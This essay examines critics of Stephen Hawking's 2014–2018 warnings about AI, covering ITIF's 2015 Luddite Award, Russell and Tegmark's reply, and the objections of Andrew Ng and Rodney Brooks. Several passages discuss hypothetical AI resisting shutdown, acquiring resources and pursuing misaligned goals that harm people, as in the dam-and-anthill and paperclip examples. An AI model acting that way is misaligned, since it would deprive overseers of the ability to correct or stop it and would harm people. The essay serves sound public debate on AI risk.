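# Critics of Stephen Hawking's warnings about artificial intelligence

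## What Hawking said about artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2018

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a Cambridge physicist known among scientists for his work on black holes and to the wider public for *A Brief History of Time*. Between 2014 and his death, he warned several times that artificial intelligence (AI) might end humanity. His best-known warning comes from an interview of 2 December 2014, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." Critics responded immediately, some in the same article.

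Hawking said this in answer to a question about his speech software. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, which Intel had just rebuilt for him. Swiftkey, a British company, had supplied a program that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. In the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, the interviewer explained that he had raised AI because of Swiftkey's part in the work. Hawking replied that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful, but that he feared a machine that could match or surpass people. He did not define "full" artificial intelligence, but in context it means at least what researchers call human-level AI, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. The BBC's headline dropped the word "full", which had distinguished the AI he feared from the AI he found useful.

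He added that a machine of this kind would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", while human beings, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". The article contains no further argument, and the interview does not explain why people would die because they had fallen behind a machine. Hawking explained this elsewhere, so a critic who has read only the BBC interview has read the least developed version of his case.

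### The article of May 2014

Hawking had published a fuller version of the warning seven months earlier, in an article in The Independent on 1 May 2014 whose headline ended "are we taking AI seriously enough?" He wrote it with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They were responding to *Transcendence*, a film with Johnny Depp about a superhuman machine. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) granted that the film makes it tempting to dismiss the idea as science fiction, but thought that doing so might be "our worst mistake in history".

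They argued from physics that the human brain is an arrangement of particles that computes, and that no physical law rules out other arrangements that compute better. They drew on the statistician I. J. Good to describe what might happen next. In 1965 Good had imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good's machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field.

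The four authors were more cautious than the BBC's later headline. They wrote that an explosive transition was "possible" but might go differently from the film. They expected benefits, including the end of war, disease and poverty, on the same scale as the dangers. They also wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

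The most quoted passage compares AI to the arrival of aliens. Hawking and his co-authors asked whether humanity, told by a superior alien civilisation that it would arrive in a few decades, would answer, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". Probably not, they wrote, yet the world was treating AI in more or less this way, since hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes did serious research on the risks. The comparison is about preparation, so the aliens need only be powerful and on their way, not hostile. But it also assumes that superintelligent machines are coming and that we know roughly when, which sceptics dispute. No one has had a message about such machines like the one the aliens send.

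In June 2014, in Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*, the comedian John Oliver raised the obvious objection that people could just unplug an artificial intelligence. Hawking answered with a joke in which scientists build an intelligent computer and ask it whether there is a God. "There is now," it replies, and lightning strikes the plug so that nobody can turn it off. The joke was not an argument, but sixteen months later he gave something closer to one.

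### Two open letters in 2015

Hawking signed two open letters on different AI issues in 2015. Both came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 with Hawking on its scientific advisory board.

The January letter is about research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that Hawking advised, dates it to 11 January and names him as a signatory in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories observe that AI is progressing steadily and that small improvements are now worth large sums of money, which attracts more investment. They recommend research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explain: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter does not use the words "superintelligence" or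 "extinction"; its strongest term for what might go wrong is "pitfalls". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, pioneers of deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on data. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities*.

The July letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people make the targeting decisions for those. The institute announced the letter on 28 July at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires, and CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) again lists Hawking among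 those who signed. The signatories thought such weapons feasible "within years, not decades". They argued that the weapons would need no rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and that in time terrorists and dictators would get them through the black market. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". By a later count from the Future of Life Institute (2015), 2,981 AI and robotics researchers had signed, along with 17,190 other people.

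The July letter warns about what people would do with fairly simple machines, and none of it depends on machines becoming smarter than people. It is also the only one of the two letters that calls for people to stop building something, which is relevant to the charge that Hawking wanted to hold technology back.

### Malice and competence

Hawking's most careful statements are his October 2015 answers to questions from Reddit users. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the ones about AI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. One questioner, who taught AI, complained of having "The Terminator Conversation" with every class. The teacher thought that software has no motives or evil morality and merely optimises whatever function its programmers wrote, and asked Hawking whether their views could be reconciled.

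Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented him. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. His example was an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project, who would not step on an ant out of spite but whose reservoir will flood a valley with an anthill in it. The ants drown because the engineer has the power to achieve a goal that has nothing to do with them. Being kinder would not help the ants unless the engineer changed the plan, and being better at building dams would only mean flooding more valleys. Hawking asked his readers not to put humanity in the position of the ants.

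Researchers call this the problem of misaligned goals, in which an AI system does harm by effectively pursuing goals that differ from what people want. The idea explains why a superintelligent machine could be dangerous, which the BBC interview did not. On this account, a machine is dangerous when its goals leave out something that people need, and it becomes more dangerous the better it works.

A biologist on the same forum asked why a machine that had not evolved would compete for resources, since living things do so because natural selection has favoured those that did. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that almost any goal gives a very intelligent system a reason to survive and acquire resources, since both make success more likely. This is the serious answer to Oliver's question about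 the plug, because a machine could resist being switched off without fearing death if being switched off would stop it from finishing its work. Whether real systems behave this way is an empirical question, and Hawking offered no evidence on it.

Several of his critics have nevertheless argued against the idea of malicious AI. After his Cambridge speech of October 2016, a writer in The Conversation mocked "fanciful killer AI robots" and argued that AI was more likely to go wrong through incompetence. The writer's example was a computer in charge of the American nuclear arsenal that mistakes a reactor meltdown for a Soviet attack. This danger is real, but it differs from the one Hawking described. Better engineering would prevent the computer's factual error, but it would not prevent the disaster in the anthill example, where the dam builder makes no mistake.

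Another questioner brought up the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and asked about mass unemployment. Hawking answered that if machines came to produce everything, everyone could live in luxury provided people shared the wealth, but most would end up poor if the machines' owners successfully lobbied against sharing it. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome, but he did not say that the machines should be stopped. Not long afterwards, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI, including Hawking.

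### The last statements

On 19 October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre in Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge's transcript, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to the human race, and added, "We do not yet know which." He was pleased that research had begun ("I am very glad that someone was listening to me!"). He also said that AI could develop "a will of its own", in conflict with ours. That phrase is hard to square with the anthill analogy in his Reddit answers. It can be read as shorthand for misaligned goals, but a listener who had not seen those answers would more naturally picture a machine that rebels. To that extent, Hawking helped create the misunderstanding he had complained about.

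In March 2017, Hawking told *The Times* that aggression, once useful to our ancestors, had become dangerous in combination with modern technology (Abramson, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally 'Destroy Us All'*). That autumn, he told *Wired* that he expected AI to become a new form of life that outperforms humans (Price, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*). *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity* (Galeon) quotes his reasoning that if people design computer viruses, "someone will design AI that improves and replicates itself". This danger comes from someone deliberately building such an AI, a possibility his earlier statements had hardly mentioned.

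Days later, on 6 November, he addressed the Web Summit in Lisbon. *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty* (Detrick, 2017) highlighted his remark that success in AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst. Ingham's *Stephen Hawking* quotes the speech at greater length, including "I am an optimist" and a call for "best practice and effective management" in AI development. In another passage Ingham quotes, Hawking borrowed a point almost word for word from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter had replied to Hawking in the BBC article of 2014 that nobody can know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us infinitely, sideline us or conceivably destroy us.

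Hawking died in March 2018, and his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), came out that October. Millard (2018) reported in *Stephen Hawking's final book offers brief answers to big questions* that his children helped to complete it. The book's chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, largely reuses earlier texts, including the aliens, the anthill, the BBC sentences about slow evolution and the joke about the plug. Hawking writes that the January 2015 letter "was meant to be informative but not alarmist". He also repeats Carpenter's view that people will stay in command of the technology for a decently long time, but attributes it only to "others". He replies that he is known as an optimist about the human race, but "I am not so sure."

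### Four claims and a missing date

Taken together, these statements contain several claims, and an objection to one of them may leave the rest standing.

Hawking argued most directly for the claim that superhuman machines are physically possible. Besides making the point about particles, he argued from evolution in the book. He said that an earthworm's brain works much as a computer does and that human brains differ from earthworms' only in degree, so a computer can in principle match or surpass a human brain. He asserted the premise about the earthworm without arguing for it. Even if the premise is true, the argument doesn't show how hard it would be to build such a computer.

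The claim that such machines could improve themselves rests on Good's reasoning. Hawking wrote on Reddit that once AI becomes better than people at designing AI, we "may face" an intelligence explosion that leaves us further behind the machines than snails are behind us. He had told the BBC that AI "would" take off. His argument supports only "may", because Good's reasoning shows that each machine could design a better successor but not how quickly. Progress might be slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

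Hawking's claim that misaligned goals would make these machines dangerous does not depend on an intelligence explosion. A system that became superhuman gradually, over fifty years, could still harm people in pursuit of its goals. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that people can reliably give machines the goals they intend, or can correct the machines afterwards.

Hawking gave no date for any of this. He came closest in a speech at Google's Zeitgeist conference in London in May 2015. Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes him as saying that computers "will overtake humans with AI" within the next 100 years. The longer quotation in Tech Monitor has "are likely to" instead of "will", and so does the book, where the forecast also depends on computers continuing to double their speed and memory every eighteen months. A century is a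 very wide margin, and speed and memory are at best a rough guide to intelligence. On Reddit, he told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that human-level AI would or would not arrive in their lifetime. Reporters were less cautious. Galeon wrote that Hawking expected superintelligence "soon", but said a few paragraphs later that he had offered no timetable.

His remaining claim, that safety research should start at once, rested on this uncertainty. He told Reddit that working out how to make AI beneficial might take decades, so it was better to begin now than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". In the book he added that people made many mistakes with fire before inventing the extinguisher, but may not get a second attempt with a powerful enough technology. He was asking for much less here than his sentence in the BBC interview suggests. Someone who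 thinks human-level AI is improbable this century could still want some people to study the problem. To reject the claim, a critic must believe that the chance is too small to bother with, or that nobody can do useful work on the safety of machines that do not yet exist.

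## The 2015 Luddite Award and the reply to it

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which gave the award, is a non-profit think tank that argues for faster technological innovation. Robert Atkinson founded it in 2006 and led it until Daniel Castro succeeded him in May 2026 (ITIF, 2026). ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists the donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Many are technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, is also on the list, although Musk was the award's other famous target. The list does not give amounts or show who funded ITIF in 2015. Companies with a large stake in AI now support a think tank that opposes restrictions on AI, which is a good reason to check its claims but not to reject them.

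ITIF created the Luddite Awards to publicise what it considered the year's worst ideas and policies on technology, and it let the public choose the winner. ITIF (2015) reported that Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas won the 2014 vote with 34 percent for stopping Tesla, Musk's electric car company, from selling cars directly to customers. The National Rifle Association came second with 27 percent for opposing smart guns. New Jersey soon allowed Tesla up to four dealerships, and in March 2015 ITIF took back the state's award. The states could get off the list by easing their restrictions, but it was much less clear what Hawking would have had to do.

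### The panel of June 2015

Half a year before it nominated Hawking, ITIF held a public discussion in Washington on whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. Atkinson sat on the panel with Stuart Russell, who had written with Hawking the year before, and Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The other panellists were Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech.

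Russell said that powerful machines must share human values or they could be dangerous, especially if they worked out how to avoid being turned off. He expected it to be hard to give machines these values, partly because people do not agree on them. Veloso thought the benefits of most technologies outweigh their risks, but she too wanted more money for research on building protections into AI. According to ITIF's own summary of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions "should be happening now". He objected to "doomsday scenarios", which he thought might dry up research funds or create a backlash that would halt progress.

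InsideSources, a news site, reported that he wanted to double or triple AI research and reproached the other panellists for telling policymakers and the media "that we could all die". Soares replied that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out the human race would matter enormously. He granted that the coverage was often sensational, and said he could hardly appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator.

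Soares's reply made clear that Atkinson had to show the danger was very small before he could show that people should stop talking about it. The warnings do harm for no benefit if the chance of extinction is negligible, but if it is around five percent, keeping quiet to protect research budgets would be indefensible. The panel members' estimates of when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, which did not help Atkinson show that the danger was small.

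### Who won the award

On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees. The first was "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, "even including respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking". The second was advocates of a ban on "killer robots", and ITIF again named Hawking, along with the linguist Noam Chomsky. The others included Wyoming, for outlawing citizen science, the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labels, and Ohio, for banning red light cameras. In the accompanying report, ITIF described "neo-Luddites" as people who want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change".

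Nearly all the nominees had blocked or limited a particular technology or business, or were trying to, but ITIF nominated the AI alarmists for what they said and the mood it might create.

The alarmists won with 27 percent after a month of online voting. The National Rifle Association had finished second with the same share a year earlier. Anyone could vote, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion and no evidence about AI.

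Newspapers reported the result on 19 January 2016, usually as an award to Hawking and Musk. City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk win 2015 Luddite Award* said that "Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk have just 'won'". Patel's *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'* added Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but conceded that "technically" the award had gone to alarmists in general. ITIF gave it to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries". In the announcement, Atkinson asked whether ITIF considered Hawking or Musk personally a Luddite and answered, "No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology who had nevertheless "given aid and comfort to an increasingly pervasive neo-Luddite impulse".

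ITIF did have Hawking in mind, since it named both him and Elon Musk in its December announcement. However, Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, wrote in The Independent that ITIF had not directly named either man as a nominee.

Bolton also confused the two open letters of 2015. He traced the award to the July letter, on autonomous weapons, and wrongly said that it warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators. Blum's *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future* also attributed the "alarmists" nomination to the July letter. Gizmodo distinguished the two letters and linked the first nomination to the January one, but wrongly described that letter as a warning of apocalypse.

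These mistakes affect how fair the award looks. Emily Price's Guardian story *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* quoted ITIF's definition of a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". Hawking wanted to hold back autonomous weapons, so the definition fits him there, whatever one thinks of the ban. But that was the second nomination, and it lost. The winning nomination was for his warnings about superhuman AI, and in the January letter he had asked for more research.

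### ITIF's argument and the reply

Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the institute behind both letters, replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). It appeared on Christmas Eve, three days after the nominations and almost a month before the result. They first objected to the label, pointing out that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the letters and that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of modern computing and control theory, had also seen a problem in superhuman machines. If such people were Luddites, they wrote, "the word has lost its meaning". This is a good argument against the word, which Atkinson stopped applying to Hawking and Musk in January. But the argument does not show that the warnings were right, because pioneers can be mistaken.

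ITIF's case started from timing. Atkinson allowed that people could debate whether machines would ever become fully autonomous, but he wrote that it "should not be debatable" that this future was "a long, long way off (more like a century than a decade)". He thought anyone who expected devices like IBM's Watson or a learning thermostat to take over the world misunderstood AI. Russell and Tegmark replied that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that surveys of AI researchers had produced answers from "never" to "not very far off". They added that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, so the work was worth starting even if nobody needed the results for many decades.

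Their second point is stronger because it holds even if Atkinson was right about the date. In May 2015 Hawking had spoken of computers overtaking humans within the next 100 years, which is almost the same as "more like a century". He and Atkinson disagreed about what to do with that time. A century now looks much too long, but the argument from timing was already weak in 2015, since Atkinson had agreed in June that safety work should be under way.

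Russell and Tegmark also complained that ITIF had misrepresented Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to start the debate. According to ITIF, Bostrom argues that AI's goals will one day be incompatible with ours and that superintelligent machines will therefore "seek to enslave or exterminate us". Atkinson then called it premature to worry about "Skynet", the computer in the *Terminator* films, becoming self-aware. Russell and Tegmark called self-awareness a "red herring".

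They did not explain further, but the objection is fair. ITIF was right that Bostrom worried about incompatible goals. But a machine with such goals could do great harm without being conscious or wanting to enslave anyone, as Hawking had explained that October with his example of the dam and the anthill. By bringing in Skynet, Atkinson replaced the argument about misaligned goals with a film plot that is much easier to dismiss.

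Atkinson's last argument for ITIF was that frightening stories make it harder for the public and policymakers to support AI research. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) quoted his warning that the "negative campaign" could dry up funding for everything except research on controlling AI. He asked what legislator would want to be "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race".

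Russell and Tegmark answered that the aim was to keep AI research going by keeping AI beneficial. They thought neglecting safety was the greater threat to funding, because an accident could destroy public confidence. Their example was the "Flash Crash", a sudden stock market collapse in which automated trading played a part. They also accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should hide risks to humanity rather than lose money. The accusation is harsher than anything he said, but it is fairly close to what his advice would have meant for a researcher who believed the risk was real.

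The two sides disagreed about whether to ban autonomous weapons. Gizmodo quoted Atkinson's view that robots would save soldiers' lives and might reduce civilian casualties if programmed to attack only known combatants. Russell and Tegmark compared the signatories to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and noted that both sciences had flourished since. The comparison counters the worry that a ban would damage AI research, but it doesn't show whether robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

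### Did the money dry up?

Atkinson's claim about funding is the easiest part of the dispute to test, and Russell and Tegmark thought events had already refuted it. They wrote that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate had intensified. They cited $10 million from Musk for safety research, $15 million from the Leverhulme foundation, and the billion dollars that Musk and others had just committed to a new non-profit, OpenAI.

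Investment in AI grew in the year after the award and was far higher a decade later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global corporate investment in AI at $25.4 billion in 2015 and $33.8 billion in 2016, a rise of a third. Investment reached $360.7 billion in 2021, fell to $201 billion by 2023, then rose to $581.7 billion in 2025, almost 23 times the 2015 figure. The 2025 total includes $214 billion for mergers and acquisitions, so it is not a measure of research spending.

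Atkinson, however, was thinking of legislators rather than companies, and American public spending on AI is much smaller than private investment. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States in 2025 alone. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the president's request for AI research and development in fiscal 2026 at $2.8 billion. These figures show that the federal government has not stopped funding AI, but a twelve-year total and a one-year request do not establish a trend, so they cannot show that Congress became keener on it.

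There is no sign in the figures that investment would have grown even faster without the warnings, though nobody can rule it out. In at least one case, worry about AI brought money in: OpenAI's founders said they wanted to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity. The Kurzweil Library and Gizmodo noticed that ITIF's December material did not mention OpenAI. In January Atkinson acknowledged the "irony" that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk.

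Atkinson's other fear, that talk of doom might lead politicians to try to stop AI, has held up better. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It is only a bill, and many things besides Hawking's interviews have made Americans uneasy about AI.

### The "myths" of 2016 and ITIF's critics

Atkinson returned to the subject in June 2016 with *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths* (Atkinson, 2016), which set out to refute five beliefs: that AI would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and exterminate humanity. He wrote that AI systems are "no different than shovels or tractors". He answered the fifth belief by saying that we would be lucky if machines became "smart enough to make us a sandwich".

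His reasons were that computer chips were improving more slowly, that progress outside deep learning was "relatively modest", and that a mind is a completely different kind of system from a machine. Deep learning, which he left out of that assessment, produced most of the later progress. He also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had advised him on the report, on how readily people overestimate machines.

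One of Atkinson's arguments would apply even to very capable machines. He wrote that people would keep control of human-level AI because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe", as with every other technology on the market. This assumes that the builders can tell beforehand whether a machine is safe, which is what safety researchers were trying to find out. Unsafe products have also stayed on the market for decades, as asbestos and leaded petrol did. Atkinson preferred to deal with risks "if and when they arise", whereas Hawking feared there might be no second attempt with a powerful enough technology. Yet the same report recommends that the government pay for research on making AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent".

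Other writers objected more to the award itself than to ITIF's reasoning. In WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016), the essayist Julie Wittes Schlack accused Atkinson and his allies of trying to shut down discussion of what new technologies might do. She argued that caution can help innovation, citing nuclear power, where doubts about safety and cost had kept research on renewable energy going while reactors were being built.

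In *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, Perelman (2016) compared the prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, with which Senator William Proxmire ridiculed government spending from 1975 to 1988. Proxmire often targeted publicly funded research, and Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull believed that the fear of humiliation had made researchers less willing to take risks. Perelman found it ironic that a think tank devoted to innovation had borrowed Proxmire's method. He said that the honest response to an exaggerated worry is to point out the error, and that the original Luddites had opposed only machines that really threatened their livelihoods, not all innovation.

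Perelman was right about the label, but he spent little time on the arguments ITIF had also offered. He suggested instead that ITIF might be trying to please the technology companies that funded it, and remarked that Atkinson had, to his knowledge, made no substantive contribution to science or technology. Hawking's critics made much the same argument against him, as a physicist talking about computers, and it is no better against Atkinson.

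### What ITIF says now

ITIF still holds the same view about extinction, but for different reasons. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the January 2015 letter, also signed this statement. David Moschella, a fellow of the think tank, replied with what was still essentially the 2015 argument. In ITIF's *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023), he wrote that machine intelligence surpassing that of humans "won't happen for a very long time, if ever". He thought there would be plenty of time to decide what to do, and that machines turning against people remained science fiction.

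In its more recent statements, ITIF argues instead that the most serious risks are largely speculative. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) dismisses proposals for a ban as "speculation, not evidence" and describes current systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". It recommends monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF (2026) published a response from Castro, who said that the benefits of AI were already tangible while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". He added that China would not stop just because America did.

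The claim that superhuman AI is a century away appears in neither statement. Castro wanted safety research, testing and security work to proceed alongside the development of more capable AI, and he wanted Congress to strengthen those efforts. Hawking had asked for safety research in January 2015, and the ban he supported that July covered only autonomous weapons.

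## Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks on why the danger is too distant

Some people who built AI for a living supported ITIF's claim that superhuman machines were about a century away, and two of the best known thought the danger was even more distant. Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a February 2015 interview with the news site Fusion, now on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, he said he did nothing to stop AI from becoming evil because it would be like "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might have colonised Mars and be dying of its pollution in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

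Ng later repeated the comparison in different words. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora, he applied it to worrying about "evil superintelligence" and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he applied it to "killer robots" at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. In the Fusion interview he had used it to explain what he chose to work on. The later versions make a stronger claim, about whether anyone should worry. But he also told the 2016 audience that he did not object to committees studying the question, as long as he did not have to sit on one.

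None of these remarks mentions Hawking, but the Fusion interviewer wrote that one could practically hear Ng "facepalming" at people like Musk and Hawking.

Ng saw no path by which the software he and his colleagues wrote could "turn evil", and most of the people he talked to did not think they were on the way to conscious machines. When the interviewer asked about sentient AI in forty years, he replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". He cited the translation programs available at the time, which had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people must learn very differently. He worried more about jobs, because he thought machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had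 displaced farm labourers. On Quora he added that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

### Whether the work could wait

The Mars comparison leaves out how long a solution takes. If human-level AI is 50 years away and making it safe takes 10, researchers can wait 40 years, but if making it safe takes 50, they should start now. Settlers on Mars could also respond to overcrowding as their population grew over decades, whereas Hawking feared that people might get only one chance to make AI safe.

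Uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive strengthens the case for starting safety research early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in 15 years, a 30 percent chance in 40 and a 60 percent chance in 100, and that the research takes 25 years. Researchers who start today have a 10 percent chance of finishing too late, because they will miss the deadline only if AI arrives in year 15. If they wait 20 years, they will finish in year 45 and also be too late if AI arrives in year 40. That raises the chance to 40 percent, even though AI is most likely to arrive in year 100.

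Ng's answer was that he did not know how to do the work productively. If researchers can learn nothing useful until year 20, because nobody has invented the kind of machine they need to study, they gain nothing by starting today. One commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought Ng's statement was accurate even for someone who had looked into the problem. Another pointed out that uncertainty about dates is no reason to be confident that there is enough time.

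Ng's own account of the field made it hard for him to be confident that the danger was distant. On Quora he wrote that nearly all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which people label the examples that a system learns from. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, but wrote that "none of us can predict when there will be one". If he was right, nobody could know that the breakthrough was centuries away.

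Stuart Russell answered Ng's Mars comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Nobody was trying to crowd Mars with people, he wrote, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, eat or drink there. The settlers would need air as soon as they landed, so someone would have to solve that problem before they left. Russell's version fits the dispute better because it makes safety part of the project. But, like Hawking's message from the aliens, it assumes the arrival, which Ng thought was a very long way off.

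### Brooks on malevolent machines

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who later advised Atkinson, made a more detailed case. He had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, a Robohub post he wrote on 11 November 2014, Brooks answered a run of warnings about "malevolent AI" from prominent people who, he noted, did not work in the field. The post does not name Hawking and predates his BBC interview by three weeks, although Hawking's article with Russell had come out in May.

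Brooks argued that a deep learning system could learn to tell whether a picture showed a cat without knowing what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It could not explain how it knew a fact or work out what would follow if that fact were false. Deep learning also did not give a machine any "intent" or overarching goals. Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need all of this, along with an understanding of human motives, and that faster computers would not supply it.

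Brooks's main example was the Roomba, which he thought had perhaps as much will of its own as any robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until the sound of dirt in its suction system fades. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, and it does not know that houses exist or that people have anything to do with the dirt.

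Brooks then asked why nobody had given such a robot a wider understanding of the world. Researchers had long known how difficult it was to connect a machine's symbols to the things they stand for, which they call the symbol grounding problem. The computer scientist Doug Lenat had spent two decades on Cyc, a collection of millions of hand-written logical sentences meant to capture common sense. Brooks called it heroic but said it had not produced a system with even a simple understanding of the world. He also compared AI with flight. People had been flying winged aircraft for more than a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, which required new mathematics as well as faster computers.

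Brooks concluded that a dangerous machine would need a direct understanding of the world, a deep understanding of people, and dexterous hands or other tools to outdo them. He expected thousands of scientists and engineers to take "most likely, centuries" to develop these abilities. He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

He was much surer of this than his evidence justified. In the same post he called the timescale of AI "a completely open question" and cited a study of 95 past predictions to show that everyone was guessing. That is as good a reason to distrust his estimate of "centuries" as it is to distrust anyone who promises human-level AI in 20 years.

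### Does the argument reach Hawking?

Hawking's considered view was that the danger of AI lay in its competence rather than malice. Ng's claim that software has no path to evil therefore does not rebut Hawking's argument, and neither does Brooks's point that deep learning does not produce hostile intent.

The Roomba even illustrates Hawking's worry. It pursues a goal without understanding that people matter, and it is harmless because it is small and weak. A much more powerful machine that also lacked this understanding would be dangerous.

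The arguments about ability in Brooks's 2014 post are the ones relevant to Hawking, because they bear on when the danger could arrive. A machine that harmed people through sheer competence would still need to understand the world and have some way of acting on it. If those abilities were centuries away, the danger Hawking described was too.

Brooks (2017) addressed misaligned goals directly in a September essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. He distinguished machines that hate people from machines that are superhumanly good at their tasks but do not share human values. The usual example of the second kind is a system that is told to make paper clips and turns all available matter into them. Brooks argued that such a program could never exist, because a machine clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing.

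This is the closest Brooks comes to answering Hawking, but it conflates understanding a harm with caring about it. Hawking's dam builder may know that the ants will drown. For his argument to work, Brooks would have to show that a machine that understands what people want will also act on it. People may be able to train machines to do so, but understanding alone does not guarantee it.

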